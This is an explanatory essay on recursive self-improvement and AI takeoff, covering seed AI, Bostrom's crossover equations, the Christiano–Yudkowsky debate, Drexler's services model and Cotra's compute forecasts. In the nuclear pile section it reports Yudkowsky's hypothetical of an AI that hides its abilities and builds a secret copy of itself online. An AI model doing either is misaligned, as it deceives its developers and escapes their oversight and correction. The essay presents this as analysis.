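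The closest real case Hanson knew was that of Douglas Engelbart, a computing pioneer who in 1962 proposed using computers to create a rapidly improving set of tools. By 1968 his team could demonstrate hypertext, video conferencing and the first mouse the public had seen. Yet the tools didn't make the team radically more productive, even at improving the tools. Engelbart lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and the team dispersed. Hanson's explanation was that good tools need thousands of small insights, which usually come from a large community of builders and users.

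Yudkowsky replied that the right comparison was with the arrival of animal brains and human brains, since even the invention of farming set too low a standard. He also pointed to "recursivity", the speed at which a competitor's output becomes a resource for its own work or changes its structure. He thought recursivity and the advantage that early gains give to later ones explained why human brains took over while Engelbart failed. Hanson said he wasn't sure he understood recursivity, and saw no reason AIs should build on their gains more than human teams with tools do.

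The distinction between weak and strong self-improvement clarifies Yudkowsky's reply. Engelbart's team could edit and share documents more easily, but they still had to come up with the next tool using the same brains. The example is good evidence that tools for a small part of the work don't produce a takeoff, but much weaker evidence about an AI that does most of the work.

Hanson's point about small insights is harder to answer. AI has since advanced through the work of many laboratories that learned from one another, and through much larger computers. A secret project would have to replace all those contributions itself. Hall had made a related argument, reported by Yampolskiy, that an early AI would do better to sell its work and buy improved hardware than to compete with a company like Intel at designing chips.

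### Returns on cognitive reinvestment

Yudkowsky's *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013) reframed the dispute as a question of how much a system gains when it uses its improved thinking to improve itself further.

In a simple model, the total gain depends heavily on this return. Suppose each gain is *k* times as large as the one before it. If *k* is 0.9, the gains never total more than ten times the first. If *k* is 1, the gains continue at a constant size. If *k* is 1.1, the gain 25 rounds after the first is almost 11 times as large.

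The return could also shrink as the process goes on. Yampolskiy describes a case Yudkowsky considered, in which each round yields only the logarithm of its input. With natural logarithms, an initial 1,000,000 units of cognitive work would yield gains of 13.8, then 2.6, then 1.0, and then nothing. Yudkowsky named three possible outcomes, from least to most steep: a fizzle, a combustion and an explosion.

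The return depends on what else changes. An AI that gets new chips every year may keep improving at a rate it couldn't sustain on fixed hardware. Cunningham and colleagues' test of self-sustaining acceleration therefore holds human labour and compute fixed. The seed AI literature had no measurements for estimating the return, because nobody had built a system that did a significant share of AI research.

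### What the concept assumed

A seed AI was a single program, which Yudkowsky at first thought would take a whole industry and an open-source effort to build. By 2001 he had added a note saying that a private research team might do it with fewer resources. He wrote that the project needed a tremendous amount of brilliant, original design, and rejected the view that a few simple principles and a lot of hardware would be enough.

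He also assumed that the AI would improve by rewriting its source code. The code that defines a modern model is fairly short, and most of what the model can do depends on its weights, the billions of numbers learned during training. Developers usually give a model new abilities by changing the training code or the data and then training again. Each round of improvement therefore needs experiments and a training run as well as new code.

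Yudkowsky wrote mostly about how much computing power an AI would need to run, and little about the compute needed for training or for testing ideas. His account also lacks a test for when a seed AI has arrived, since his definition doesn't specify how much of its own design the program must understand or how large its improvements must be. Setting such thresholds is still a problem, and the Institute for Security and Technology's *Recursive Self Improvement Initiative* aims to identify practical ones for systems that can modify their own behaviour.

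### A model that writes its successor's training code

A model that writes the training code for its successor but never edits its own weights isn't a seed AI by the literal 1999 definition, because it rewrites another system's code. Claude roughly fits this description, although people share the work. The seed AI entry on LessWrong, an internet forum that Yudkowsky founded, requires self-improvement without human intervention, which would exclude the model for a different reason. That requirement is stricter than Yudkowsky's own account, in which programmers do most of the work at first.

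Yampolskiy is more flexible about what counts as the "self". A system that kept improving would eventually replace most of its code, so he suggests thinking of self-improvement as building a different system that achieves the same goals better. He calls the process indirect when people and AI do it together, but he doubts that it is really self-improvement if the people stay the same.

Self-improvement is recursive when the gains improve whatever is making the improvements, whether or not a model edits its own weights. For example, a model that writes better training code can produce a successor that writes better training code still. If the successor takes over the job, the next round of improvement starts from a better model. Ordinary training changes a model's weights many times, but a fixed procedure makes the changes, so the process is only weakly self-improving in Yudkowsky's sense.

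In Yudkowsky's table, such a model belongs in the third epoch if people still supply most of the ideas, and in the fourth if its ideas are of the same kind as theirs. Deciding which epoch applies requires working out how much of each new model's improvement came from the previous model and how much came from people and chips. Nick Bostrom kept the term "seed AI" and defined his next milestone, the crossover, by how much the system contributes to its own improvement compared with everyone else.

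## The crossover point

The crossover is the point beyond which an AI system improves mainly through its own work rather than others' work on it. Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) introduced the term in its fourth chapter, on how quickly a machine might go from human level to far beyond it. Bostrom counted designing a successor as self-improvement, so a model that writes the next model's training code can reach the crossover.

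Bostrom expected growth to be especially explosive just after the crossover, so a modest lead could become decisive. In one of his examples, a project takes nine months to get from human level to the crossover and only three more to reach superintelligence. A rival six months behind would still be three months short of the crossover when the leader reached superintelligence.

### Optimization power and recalcitrance

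Bostrom's model is a single equation, in which *I* is the system's intelligence:

d*I*/d*t* = *O*/*R*

*O* is optimization power, the quality-weighted design effort that goes into improving the system. *R* is recalcitrance, the effort that each unit of improvement takes.

The effort to improve the system comes from the system itself, the project's staff and the rest of the world, to the extent that outside research or better chips help this system. The system reaches the crossover when it supplies more of this effort than everyone else combined. Bostrom added that the crossover might happen over a period of time, as the system overtakes outside researchers on one task after another.

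He called the equation qualitative, since he had no units for intelligence or design effort. It is true by definition, because recalcitrance is the effort that a gain turns out to need, so the predictions all come from assumptions about how *O* and *R* change as the system improves.

### How fast intelligence grows

Suppose a system starts with an intelligence of 1 and a recalcitrance of 1. If people supply 1 unit of effort a year and the system supplies none, intelligence rises by 1 each year. It takes 9 years to reach 10 and 999 years to reach 1,000.

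If the system supplies all the effort, in proportion to its intelligence, the equation becomes d*I*/d*t* = *I* and intelligence grows exponentially, as *I* = *e*ᵗ. It doubles about every eight months and reaches 1,000 in 6.9 years.

If people also supply 10 units of effort, then d*I*/d*t* = *I* + 10. The system reaches the crossover after about seven months, when its own effort matches the 10 units from people. By then the rate of improvement has risen from 11 units a year to 20. The rate doesn't jump at the crossover, because the system has contributed to its own improvement from the start.

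Changes in recalcitrance matter much more. In every case in the table below, the system supplies all the effort and starts by improving 1 unit a year.

| Recalcitrance | Rate of improvement | Years to reach 10 | Years to reach 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falls as 1/*I* | *I*² | 0.9 | 0.999 |
| Constant | *I* | 2.3 | 6.9 |
| Rises as √*I* | √*I* | 4.3 | 61 |
| Rises as *I* | 1 | 9 | 999 |
| Rises as *I*² | 1/*I* | 49.5 | 500,000 |

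If recalcitrance falls as 1/*I*, the solution is *I* = 1/(1 − *t*), which goes to infinity after one year. If recalcitrance rises in proportion to intelligence, the added difficulty cancels the added ability, and there is no explosion. If it rises any faster, the system's improvement keeps slowing. Bostrom argued that growth would be explosive for a fairly wide range of recalcitrance curves. That holds if recalcitrance falls, stays constant or rises slightly, but even a square-root rise makes a thousandfold gain take about nine times as long as with constant recalcitrance.

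He illustrated falling recalcitrance with a system that doubles every 18 months through human effort alone. Let *c* be that human effort. After the crossover the system adds its own, so d*I*/d*t* = (*c* + *I*)*I*. With *t* in months, the solution is

*I*/*c* = 1/(2^(1 − *t*/18) − 1)

The system's intelligence doubles in 7.5 months. It reaches ten times its starting level after 15.5 months and a thousand times that level just before 18 months, when the model goes to infinity. People working alone would have doubled it once in that time.

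The 18-month figure comes from Moore's law, the historical trend in computing power per dollar, combined with software advances. But the chip industry sustained that trend by adding more and more money and researchers, as Bostrom acknowledged in a note. The trend is therefore poor evidence that constant effort would produce steady doubling.

The infinity also depends on treating improvement as continuous, as the philosopher Toby Ord shows in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026). In practice a system has to finish one improvement before using it to make the next. If growth at the rate *I*² happens in rounds of one year, intelligence goes from 1 to 2, 6, 42 and then 1,806. This is faster than exponential growth, but intelligence never becomes infinite. It reaches infinity only if the rounds shrink towards zero quickly enough. In Bostrom's example the last hundredfold gain takes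 less than two and a half months, which is shorter than some training runs today.

### Two meanings of "mainly"

A system could "mainly" drive its own improvement in at least two senses. It might supply most of the research labour, or most of the progress might disappear without it.

The share of progress that would disappear depends only on how much AI speeds things up. If progress goes at pace *v* without AI and *mv* with it, then removing the AI would lose *mv* − *v*. As a share of the actual pace, this is

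(*mv* − *v*)/*mv* = 1 − 1/*m*

AI accounts for a third of progress if it makes progress 1.5 times as fast, and three quarters if it makes progress four times as fast. By this measure, the crossover comes at *m* = 2, where AI accounts for half.

The two senses coincide in Bostrom's model. When the system supplies as much effort as everyone else combined, both total effort and the pace are twice what they would be without it.

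In real research, human and AI effort don't simply add together. Suppose AI takes over tasks that used to fill 60% of a ten-month project and does them three times as fast, while people do the rest at their old speed. If the tasks must happen one after another, the project now takes six months. AI does most of what used to be human work, but *m* is only 1.67 and AI accounts for 40% of the progress. In *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, the economist Benjamin Jones makes the general point that the speed-up depends on AI's share of the tasks, its productivity at them and the strength of the bottlenecks.

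The reverse is also possible. An AI that did nothing except choose experiments might do 1% of the work and still double the pace.

The answer also depends on which kind of progress *m* measures. For a laboratory where coding used to fill half the researchers' time and AI now multiplies code output by eight, Kwa's model and Redwood Research's rules of thumb give these shares:

| What *m* measures | *m* | Share due to AI |
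|---|---|---|
| Code output | 8 | 88% |
| Research labour | 2.83 | 65% |
| Software progress | 1.77 | 44% |
| Overall AI progress | 1.51 | 34% |

This laboratory has passed the crossover for code and research labour, but not for software progress or overall progress. The measurements companies published in 2026 are ambiguous in the same way.

Shares calculated this way don't have to add up to 100%. The laboratory would make no progress without its chips, so by the same test the chips account for 100% of its progress. A 50% share for AI therefore doesn't mean that people and chips account for only the other half.

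### Whether recalcitrance would be low

Bostrom thought takeoff was more likely to last minutes to years than decades, partly because AI might become easier to improve around human level. Finding one missing insight could take an AI from below human level to far above it. A system that read with a ten-year-old's understanding but far faster could master the Library of Congress within weeks. A project could also buy more computers and run more copies of its AI.

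Katja Grace, a researcher who led an online reading group on the book, reconstructed the argument in ten steps in *Superintelligence 6* (2014) and said she didn't think it held. A commenter in the group objected that a project would already have used easy sources of improvement, such as text and computers, before its AI reached human level. The commenter was right about text, since developers trained language models on much of the internet while the models were still far worse than people at research.

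It was less accurate about hardware. Chan and colleagues estimate that if AI matched expert researchers at today's running costs, a single leading developer's chips could do the work of at least millions of top researchers. Such companies employ thousands. They already own the chips, but can't use them this way until the AI is good enough.

Grace thought the most controversial step was the one before the crossover, which relies on assuming either that growth is already explosive or that the crossover is close. She asked what would happen if Google made its search engine 10% faster. If its staff spend 0.5% of their working time on searches, they save 0.05% of their time, and the next improvement comes 1.0005 times as fast. A product has to help with most of what its makers do before this kind of feedback matters. AI that writes code, runs experiments and analyses the results comes much closer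 to that than a search engine.

Bostrom also expected a promising AI project to attract more money and researchers, which would raise optimization power before the crossover. Grace looked for a similar effect in renewable energy, where government funding rose steeply in the early 1980s, and found surprisingly little relationship between funding and progress. But this evidence comes from only one technology, and research funding can take years to produce results.

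### Whether recalcitrance would rise

Sebastian Benthall argued in *Don't Fear the Reaper* (2017) that recalcitrance might rise with intelligence, which could turn exponential growth into linear growth. Bostrom had discussed this possibility, although Benthall said he didn't mention it. Bostrom wrote that the easiest improvements often come first, and argued that a fast takeoff could happen even if recalcitrance rose moderately.

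Benthall's more original argument is about prediction, which many other abilities depend on. A system can predict better by calculating more accurately or faster, by starting from better assumptions, or by getting better data. It can't calculate more accurately than perfectly, or faster than its hardware allows. It can't improve its starting assumptions intelligently without evidence, and new evidence has to come from the outside world. Benthall concluded that a system can't improve very much just by modifying itself.

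These limits exist, but they may be a long way off. AI training has become hundreds of times more efficient since 2019 without reaching a ceiling. AI developers also don't rely on self-modification alone, because their systems can run experiments and the companies can buy more chips. Benthall himself said the argument wasn't decisive and that much depends on how hard it is to get data and hardware.

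Progress after full automation depends on whether research gets harder faster than the AI workforce grows. Chan and colleagues summarise this balance in a number, *r*, the returns to research effort. Progress accelerates if *r* is above 1 and fades if it is below 1. The historical estimates they cite, for three areas of AI research, range from 1.2 to 1.9. In that range, research effort must rise between about 1.8-fold (at 1.2) and 1.4-fold (at 1.9) with each doubling of efficiency to keep the pace steady. But if AI does all the research, doubling its efficiency also doubles the workforce that the same chips can run, so progress speeds up. If *r* stayed in this range and nothing else slowed progress, the pace would increase tenfold within about a year and a half.

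In Bostrom's terms, this is falling recalcitrance, even though each doubling takes more effort than the last. Going from 100 to 200 adds a hundred times as many units as going from 1 to 2, so the effort per unit can fall while the effort per doubling rises. Whether recalcitrance rises or falls therefore depends on the scale used for intelligence. Ord's example is chess programs, whose progress looks roughly linear in Elo ratings but exponential in their odds of beating a fixed opponent.

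The estimates of *r* are uncertain, and a larger workforce isn't always more capable. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* distinguishes AI that does its current tasks with less compute from AI that can do new tasks. It rejects as implausible the idea that enough first-year computer science students could do better research than Alec Radford, a leading AI researcher. Compute for experiments may also run short. According to Chan and colleagues, the limited data suggest that software alone can't produce an explosion if experiments must grow in proportion to the largest training runs, but it is unclear whether they must.

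### Whether one system would get there

Even very fast growth doesn't guarantee a system will reach the crossover, because the rest of the world may be improving too. A commenter in Grace's reading group pointed out that a huge project might still get most of its improvements by trading with everyone else, including other AI projects growing just as fast.

Suppose a laboratory's AI supplies 40% of the effort behind its next model and its staff supply 20%. The other 40% comes from other laboratories' published work, most of which those laboratories' AI systems produced. If every laboratory is in the same position, AI does most of the work of improving AI, but no single system has reached the crossover.

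## Self-improvement spread over many systems and people

The self-improvement loop may run through the research process as a whole if AI can do most of the work of improving AI before any single system reaches the crossover. Paul Christiano, then a researcher at OpenAI, argued in 2018 that AI would speed up AI research gradually, well before it could do the research alone. A year later Eric Drexler, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, described AI automating research one task at a time, without any program that edits itself.

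### Mediocre self-improvers come first

In *Takeoff speeds*, Christiano (2018) expects AI that is mediocre at improving AI to come before AI that is great at it, because a slightly worse version of a technology is easier to build. The mediocre version would still be valuable, so developers would use it, and progress would already have sped up by the time the better version arrived.

Investors also have a reason to fund a less capable version first. If a company could raise a certain sum to train an AI able to take over the world, someone could probably have raised half as much six months earlier, trained an AI able to transform the world but not take it over, and made enormous profits in between.

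Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021) debated the essay, first in written comments by Yudkowsky and then in conversation. Yudkowsky's main counterexample was the chimpanzee, which has most of the brain machinery that people have but far less than a tenth of their effect on the world. Christiano answered that evolution never selected chimps for being useful at science, whereas AI developers try to make every system as useful as they can. Yudkowsky replied that human evolution still proves that a small change in design can bring many abilities at once, whatever evolution was selecting for.

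Events have favoured Christiano's view on coding. In 2021 he predicted "crappy coding assistants", then slightly better ones, and said they would speed up coding very significantly before any takeoff. Five years later Claude was writing most of Anthropic's code, while people still chose the research problems. This is weaker evidence about the last step, when AI goes from helping researchers to replacing them.

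### Takeoff measured by the economy

Christiano defined a slow takeoff as one in which world output doubles over some complete four-year period before it first doubles in a single year. Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19% a year, while at 3% a year it takes about 23 years.

The research group AI Impacts compares Christiano's definition of a slow takeoff with Bostrom's, in which a slow takeoff lasts decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes to days. Much of what Christiano calls slow is moderate by Bostrom's standard.

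*A slow takeoff might still look fast* describes an economy in which AI output simply adds to human output and triples every year. If human output grows by 3% a year and AI output draws level with it at the end of the fourth year, the economy grows like this:

| Year | Growth in total output | AI's share of output at year's end |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6% | 4% |
| 2 | 11% | 11% |
| 3 | 24% | 26% |
| 4 | 53% | 50% |
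| 5 | 102% | 74% |

Output more than doubles over the first four years and doubles again in the fifth, so the takeoff is slow. But AI produces only about 1% of output at the start, and a government that waited for unusual growth would have two or three years to react.

Yudkowsky objected to using the economy as a measure at all. He expected growth to stay near 5% a year until an AI killed everyone, because regulation and slow adoption would keep weaker systems from doubling world output. His example was vaccines, which researchers could already design in a day, while approval took far longer. Technologik's *Musings on Recursive Self-Improvement* likewise separates faster model improvement from the models' effects on society, which depend on deployment and adoption. This distinction is a serious problem for using Christiano's definition as a milestone for AI research. Laboratories could automate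 most of their work years before world output reflected it, and output could also surge because of AI that was useless for research.

### The nuclear pile

Yudkowsky objected to the idea of a mediocre self-improver with an analogy to a nuclear pile, in which each fission releases neutrons that may set off further fissions. If each generation of neutrons is 0.999 times as large as the last, the reaction shrinks to about 1/22,000 of its starting size after 10,000 generations, but if each is 1.001 times as large, it grows about 22,000-fold. If AI self-improvement has a similar threshold, there might be little sign in an AI just below it of what one just above it would do.

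However, the comparison leaves out how long a generation takes. Neutron generations last a tiny fraction of a second. If each round of AI improvement needs a three-month training run, 10,000 rounds take 2,500 years, and a factor of 1.001 per round adds 0.4% a year. A sudden takeoff therefore requires a factor well above 1, or very short rounds.

Yudkowsky thought both could change quickly. In one scenario, which he offered as one of many, a company's AI helps to build smaller AIs and then starts working on its own design. The early results excite its developers, who give it ten times the computing power. It becomes general enough to realise that it should hide its abilities, and builds a secret copy of itself elsewhere on the internet.

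Christiano answered by proposing his own milestone, the point at which AI makes people and AI together twice as good at further AI progress. The next doubling of speed might take six months and the one after that three. If the intervals kept halving, progress would accelerate into the kind of speed explosion that Chalmers described, so Christiano's view allows for a very fast takeoff. But he expected it to start at a familiar pace, because AI would take over from human researchers when it improved AI about as fast as they do. An AI that could double its abilities in ten seconds would have had predecessors that took a year, and those would already have taken over the research.

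That argument works if ability rises in small steps, but Yudkowsky denied that it must. He cited AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that broke the trend in computer Go. Christiano said such jumps are easier in fields that have had little investment, and that AI research would be heavily funded by the time it mattered. It now is, which makes a cheap jump by a small team less likely but doesn't rule out a large jump by a leading laboratory.

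Yudkowsky also asked whether the milestone would count as met if AI doubled the speed of everything except journal editors. Christiano said he meant the output of the entire field, including any bottlenecks. His milestone applies the crossover condition, a doubled pace, to a whole field instead of one system.

### Research as a collection of services

Drexler (2019) reached a similar picture by looking at what researchers do. In the slides *The Comprehensive AI Services framework*, he calls research and development "a bunch of tasks to automate". He argues that advances in AI will make it possible to automate all human tasks, a few at a time. Since these include the parts of AI R&D that people still do, he concludes that it will become possible to automate all of AI R&D in the same gradual way.

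*Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) treats each automated task as a service, like translation or internet search. By 2017, researchers had programs that tuned training settings, searched for better network designs and discovered better learning algorithms. People still had to decide which designs a program should search through, and Drexler expected them to supply the fundamental ideas for some time. But even narrow automation could help people test and apply those ideas much faster.

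An improvement in this model might start with a program that finds a better network component. Developers add the component to a shared library, and another team combines it with new training data to build a better programming tool. Researchers then use that tool to write the next search program. The tools have improved the process of making tools, though none has changed itself. Drexler called this recursive technology improvement and wrote that it had no "locus of activity" corresponding to self-improvement. He expected people to move gradually from technical work to describing tasks and evaluating the results.

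### Why build a self-modifying agent?

Drexler thought fast progress did not require an agent that rewrites itself. Such an agent would have to do everything that an automated research process does, from designing algorithms to testing them. Putting all this inside one agent only hides the complexity and adds the difficulty of making the agent autonomous.

The agent would also arrive too late to cause the acceleration. Any AI that can improve itself can build AI, and its developers would have used earlier versions of that ability to speed up their ordinary research. This argument is close to Christiano's, and it is the strongest of Drexler's reasons because it does not depend on what kind of AI people will prefer.

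He also doubted that customers would gain much from such an agent. People want AI for tasks such as translating a document or designing a spacecraft, and a translation system doesn't need to be able to develop AI. If one of the available services can develop new services, the whole collection can eventually do anything a general agent could. Separate systems can also check one another's work, and developers can test an unchanging version of a system before they release it.

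Drexler didn't think this would prevent dangerous agents. He expected people to build them unless someone actively intervened, and he acknowledged that automated AI development would make such agents easier to build. He hoped powerful services would help people contain the agents by then.

### Whether agents would win anyway

Gwern's *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* argues that AI that acts on its own and learns how to learn will be more intelligent, more efficient and worth more money than AI that only advises people. If so, a laboratory that insisted on separate services would lose to one that built integrated agents. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, on the website If Anyone Builds It, adds that companies are making their systems more agent-like because customers want agents, and that training systems to be effective also pushes them in that direction.

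The market has largely supported Drexler's view, since companies have found agents very valuable without needing any that redesign themselves. AI companies now sell agents that plan and carry out long tasks, but the AI services Drexler described always included agents with bounded tasks. A coding agent that works for a day on a fixed set of weights is still one of these.

Large language models are a greater problem for Drexler's picture, because he expected efficiency to favour specialised components, and one model can now write code, translate and review a research plan. His later update, *Reframing Superintelligence + LLMs + 4 years*, keeps the central idea and locates general intelligence in flexible systems of services. In *Import AI 441*, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark (2026) still credits Drexler with seeing, before ChatGPT, that people would first meet powerful AI as many interacting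 services rather than as one inscrutable agent.

Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* (2019) took the services model to mean that human researchers would remain necessary in practice, and that automating every part of AI research would be an odd project that nobody would choose first. Drexler himself, however, expects automation to approach completeness. OpenAI's plan for an automated AI researcher by 2028 suggests that at least one leading company wants full automation.

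### Milestones before full autonomy

If research is a collection of tasks, a milestone can be a degree of automation. Drexler proposed watching the automation of AI R&D as a leading indicator of faster progress. He warned that focusing only on full automation would distract people from how partial automation speeds up further automation. Davidson later built a forecasting model from this kind of idea by counting tasks.

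Neither Drexler nor Christiano said how to measure the degree. Drexler wrote of rising AI progress per unit of human effort, but a company could double that figure by dismissing half its researchers and progressing at the same pace. Christiano's doubling avoids this problem because it measures the pace itself. He suggested tracking the pace by how quickly the compute needed for a given task falls, or by how the quality of results changes when resources stay fixed. Yudkowsky doubted that the first measure would reveal much of importance.

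### A laboratory where agents write the code

For Christiano, a laboratory in which hundreds of AI agents write most of the code and people choose the experiments is the mediocre self-improver he predicted. To meet his milestone, it would have to double the pace of progress across the whole field. By the rules of thumb used earlier, eight times as much code makes overall progress only about 1.5 times as fast, even within that laboratory.

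The arrangement could still end abruptly. Suppose choosing experiments used to take a fifth of a project's time, the agents do everything else 20 times faster, and there are always enough chips. The project then runs 4.2 times as fast as it did without AI. If AI takes over choosing experiments and also does that 20 times faster, the speed-up jumps to 20. If AI advice first halves the time people spend choosing, and later halves it again, the speed-up goes from 4.2 to 7.1 to 11 before it reaches 20.

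Christiano expected the gradual path, in which people add only modestly to output by the time they leave the process. He also said a hard takeoff was very likely if people refused to use AI for research, or couldn't, and then one day changed their minds. A laboratory that required human approval for every experiment and suddenly dropped the rule would be a small-scale example. Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement* argues that self-improvement is real but doesn't lead to a fast takeoff. In this laboratory, a shortage of chips for experiments could prevent one.

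Drexler's account also fits the laboratory well. Its people increasingly set tasks and judge results, and its improvements come through code, data and training runs without any agent editing itself. But the agents may all be copies of one model, and the laboratory may be using them to build that model's replacement, which Bostrom would count as the system improving itself. Using copies would also weaken the safeguards Drexler had in mind, which rely on diverse systems to check each other's work, because a copy reviewing another copy's code may miss the same mistakes.

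## Transformative AI and the automation of science

Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, defined transformative AI as AI that brings about a change at least as large as the agricultural or industrial revolution. He was explaining what kind of AI Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker, wanted to prepare for. His definition identifies a milestone by its effect, and two years later Christiano measured the speed of takeoff by its effect on the economy.

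### An effect instead of an ability

Karnofsky also gave a more detailed definition, which AI can meet in any of three ways:

1. It can do everything human scientists do to develop some other technology, without their help, and that technology ultimately gets most of the credit for a change on this scale.
2. It can do the work that made up most full-time jobs, or more than half of all wages, in 2016, at about the cost of employing people.
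3. It is itself the main cause of the change, for example as a system of surveillance or autonomous weapons.

Open Philanthropy chose causes partly by asking how large their effects could be in the most extreme case, so the largest changes in history were a natural standard. Defining AI by its effect also avoided several arguments. Ajeya Cotra, then an analyst at Open Philanthropy, told Filan (2021) in the interview *Forecasting Transformative AI* that the definition left open whether the AI would be one program or many, and whether it could feel or love.

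The term "transformative AI" also covers AI with large gaps in its abilities. A system that could read the scientific literature, propose hypotheses and design experiments might transform the world even if it could not do most other jobs. *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) finds a precedent in the economist and AI pioneer Herbert Simon, who in 1965 discussed machines that could replace people in any organisation in purely economic terms.

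The term's disadvantage is its vagueness. *Defining and Unpacking Transformative AI* (2019) notes that some writers used it for changes like those brought by electricity, and others for much larger ones. Open Philanthropy meant the larger kind. Its charts of six measures of human power and well-being across recorded history show a far bigger change after the industrial revolution than around the Black Death or the world wars. Cotra made the idea more precise by requiring economic growth to become ten times faster. The world economy would then double every two and a half years instead of every 25, growing about 32% a year instead of 2.8%.

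### From an effect to an amount of compute

Forecasting a change in the world economy directly is very hard. In *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, Cotra (2020) instead estimated how much compute it would take to train one model that would cause the change if people ran copies of it everywhere, and when someone could afford that much. The biological anchors are quantities from nature, such as the computing power of the brain, that give a rough idea of the compute needed.

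Cotra's main calculation starts with the brain's synapses, of which there are up to about 10¹⁵. Each fires about once a second, and she counted each firing as one to ten arithmetic operations, or FLOP. Her central estimate for the brain was 10¹⁵ FLOP per second. Human designs are often less efficient than natural ones, so she raised the figure about a hundredfold. She then cut it tenfold because a transformative model needn't do everything a brain does. The result was 10¹⁶ FLOP for each second of thinking at human speed.

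The compute needed to train the model is

*C* = *F* × *H* × *D*

*F* is the 10¹⁶ FLOP per second and *D* is the number of data points the model learns from. *H* is the "effective horizon length", the number of seconds the model has to work before it gets useful feedback. This is about a second for a model that predicts the next word, but it might be an hour for one that learns by solving hard mathematics problems.

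Cotra assumed that *D* rises as the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model) to the power 0.8. A reader's comment on *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* (Cotra 2022) gives the report's median as 22 trillion data points. With a horizon of 32 seconds, training takes 10¹⁶ × 32 × 2.2 × 10¹³, or about 7 × 10³⁰ FLOP. With a horizon of a year, it takes a million times as much. Cotra considered everything from a second to several years plausible, and called the horizon her biggest source of uncertainty.

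She used three versions of this calculation, with short, medium and long horizons, and three other anchors:

| Anchor | Compute needed to train a transformative model |
|---|---|
| Lifetime | What a brain uses while growing up, about 10²⁴ FLOP over 30 years |
| Neural network, short to long horizon | Between about 10³¹ and 10³⁸ FLOP, by the formula above |
| Genome | Enough to train a model with as many parameters as the human genome has bytes |
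| Evolution | What the brains of all our ancestors used, back to the first animals with neurons |

Cotra weighted the anchors by how plausible she found them. She gave the lifetime anchor little weight because AI models had always needed far more practice than people to learn a task. She also reasoned that if transformative AI cost only a million dollars, someone would already have built it. Epoch AI's *Grokking Bioanchors* notes that she reserved 10% of the total weight for the possibility that every anchor was much too low.

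The last step in Cotra's forecast was to estimate how much compute developers could afford. She estimated that a dollar bought 10¹⁷ FLOP in 2020 and that a developer might spend a billion dollars on one training run, enough for 10²⁶ FLOP. She expected chips to get cheaper, algorithms to become more efficient, and spending to rise to about 1% of GDP. The chance of transformative AI by a given year was then roughly the chance that the required compute would be affordable by that year. Her median forecast was 2052.

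### What happened to the inputs

By 2026 that date looked much too late. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* traces most of the error to algorithmic progress. Cotra expected algorithms to become about 30% more efficient each year, but the actual gain was about 200%. As a result, effective compute grew 10.7-fold a year instead of 3.6-fold.

These differences compound quickly. GPT-3, the leading language model of 2020, took about 10²³ FLOP to train. If transformative AI needs a trillion times as much effective compute, growth of 3.6-fold a year would reach that level in about 22 years, in 2042, and growth of 10.7-fold would take 12 years. Correcting only the figure for algorithms would shorten the 22 years to 13. Cotra's date was later than 2042 partly because she expected spending to grow more slowly after the first few years.

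Cotra's estimate of algorithmic progress came mainly from a study of image recognition, in which the compute needed to match a 2012 model had halved every 16 months. She assumed slower progress for transformative AI, because researchers couldn't work directly on a task that no model could yet do. But researchers had already found many of the easy improvements in image recognition, and there was more left to find at the frontier. Cotra had warned that she had done very little research on this input. In 2022, she also found that a dollar had bought nearly ten times as much compute in 2020 as she had estimated.

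The anchors are harder to check, since nobody can confirm how much compute transformative AI needs until it exists. But the forecast doesn't depend much on the stranger anchors. Astral Codex Ten finds that keeping only the brain-sized model with a horizon of hours to days barely changes the date. *Contra Alexander's Half-Defence of Bio Anchors* replies that estimating the compute needed was the hard part, and that Cotra got it seriously wrong.

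Another objection is that the adjustment for human designs had little to do with AI. Cotra had made comparisons such as cameras with eyes and solar panels with leaves. In a comment reported in Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 422*, David Schneider-Joseph pointed out that these comparisons would have given nearly the same answer 20 years earlier or later. Filan had raised a similar problem in 2021. Cotra answered that her range was wide enough to cover ten years of algorithmic progress in either direction. That was reasonable at the rate she expected, but ten years of progress at the actual rate is a factor of about 59,000.

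The method could also shift forecasts in the wrong direction. In 2022 researchers found that developers could get better models from the same compute by using smaller models and more data. Cotra counted this as a reason to expect transformative AI later, because she had fixed the size of the model, and a model of that size now seemed to need more data. A reader objected that a more efficient way to train AI couldn't delay it. The reader was right unless brains are close to the best balance of size and experience, and there is little reason to think so, since an animal can't easily double the length of its childhood.

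### PASTA

Karnofsky's *Forecasting Transformative AI, Part 1* (2021) focuses on one kind of transformative AI, a "Process for Automating Scientific and Technological Advancement", or PASTA. PASTA is an AI system, or a set of them, that can do essentially all the human work needed to speed up science and technology. Karnofsky chose it partly to avoid arguments about artificial general intelligence, since something narrower could be enough to transform the world.

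He imagined some AIs learning to write papers, others to criticise designs, and others to judge whether a result was original or correct. "Manager" AIs could then divide up the work. He expected companies to develop these tools separately for their own purposes, rather than as a single deliberate project, until together the tools could do everything that used to need a human scientist.

The argument that PASTA would lead to explosive growth starts from the premises that new ideas drive technological progress and that the number of minds limits how fast those ideas come. If AI can do every part of this work, the slow growth of the human population no longer limits progress. The resulting wealth and technology can then pay for more AI, which produces more ideas. Karnofsky's *The Duplicator* applies the same reasoning to a machine that instantly copies people. Cold Takes' *Digital People Would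 Be An Even Bigger Deal (Final Section)* suggests that such copying could make the economy double every year or month, until it reached some limit.

A small example shows why copying matters. Suppose 100 minds each produce one unit of output a year. Adding another mind takes ten units, and the ideas from every 20 minds raise productivity by 1% a year.

| Year | Minds | Output per mind | Growth in output over the last year |
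|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 170 | 1.3 | 21% |
| 10 | 363 | 2.3 | 38% |
| 15 | 1,728 | 9.1 | 146% |

If the number of minds stayed at 100, output would grow by 5% every year. If a shortage of chips stopped the copying at 200 minds, growth would settle at 10%. The example also assumes that ideas never get harder to find, and Karnofsky's conclusion holds only if they don't get harder to find too quickly. Some research, such as clinical trials, also depends on physical processes that take time.

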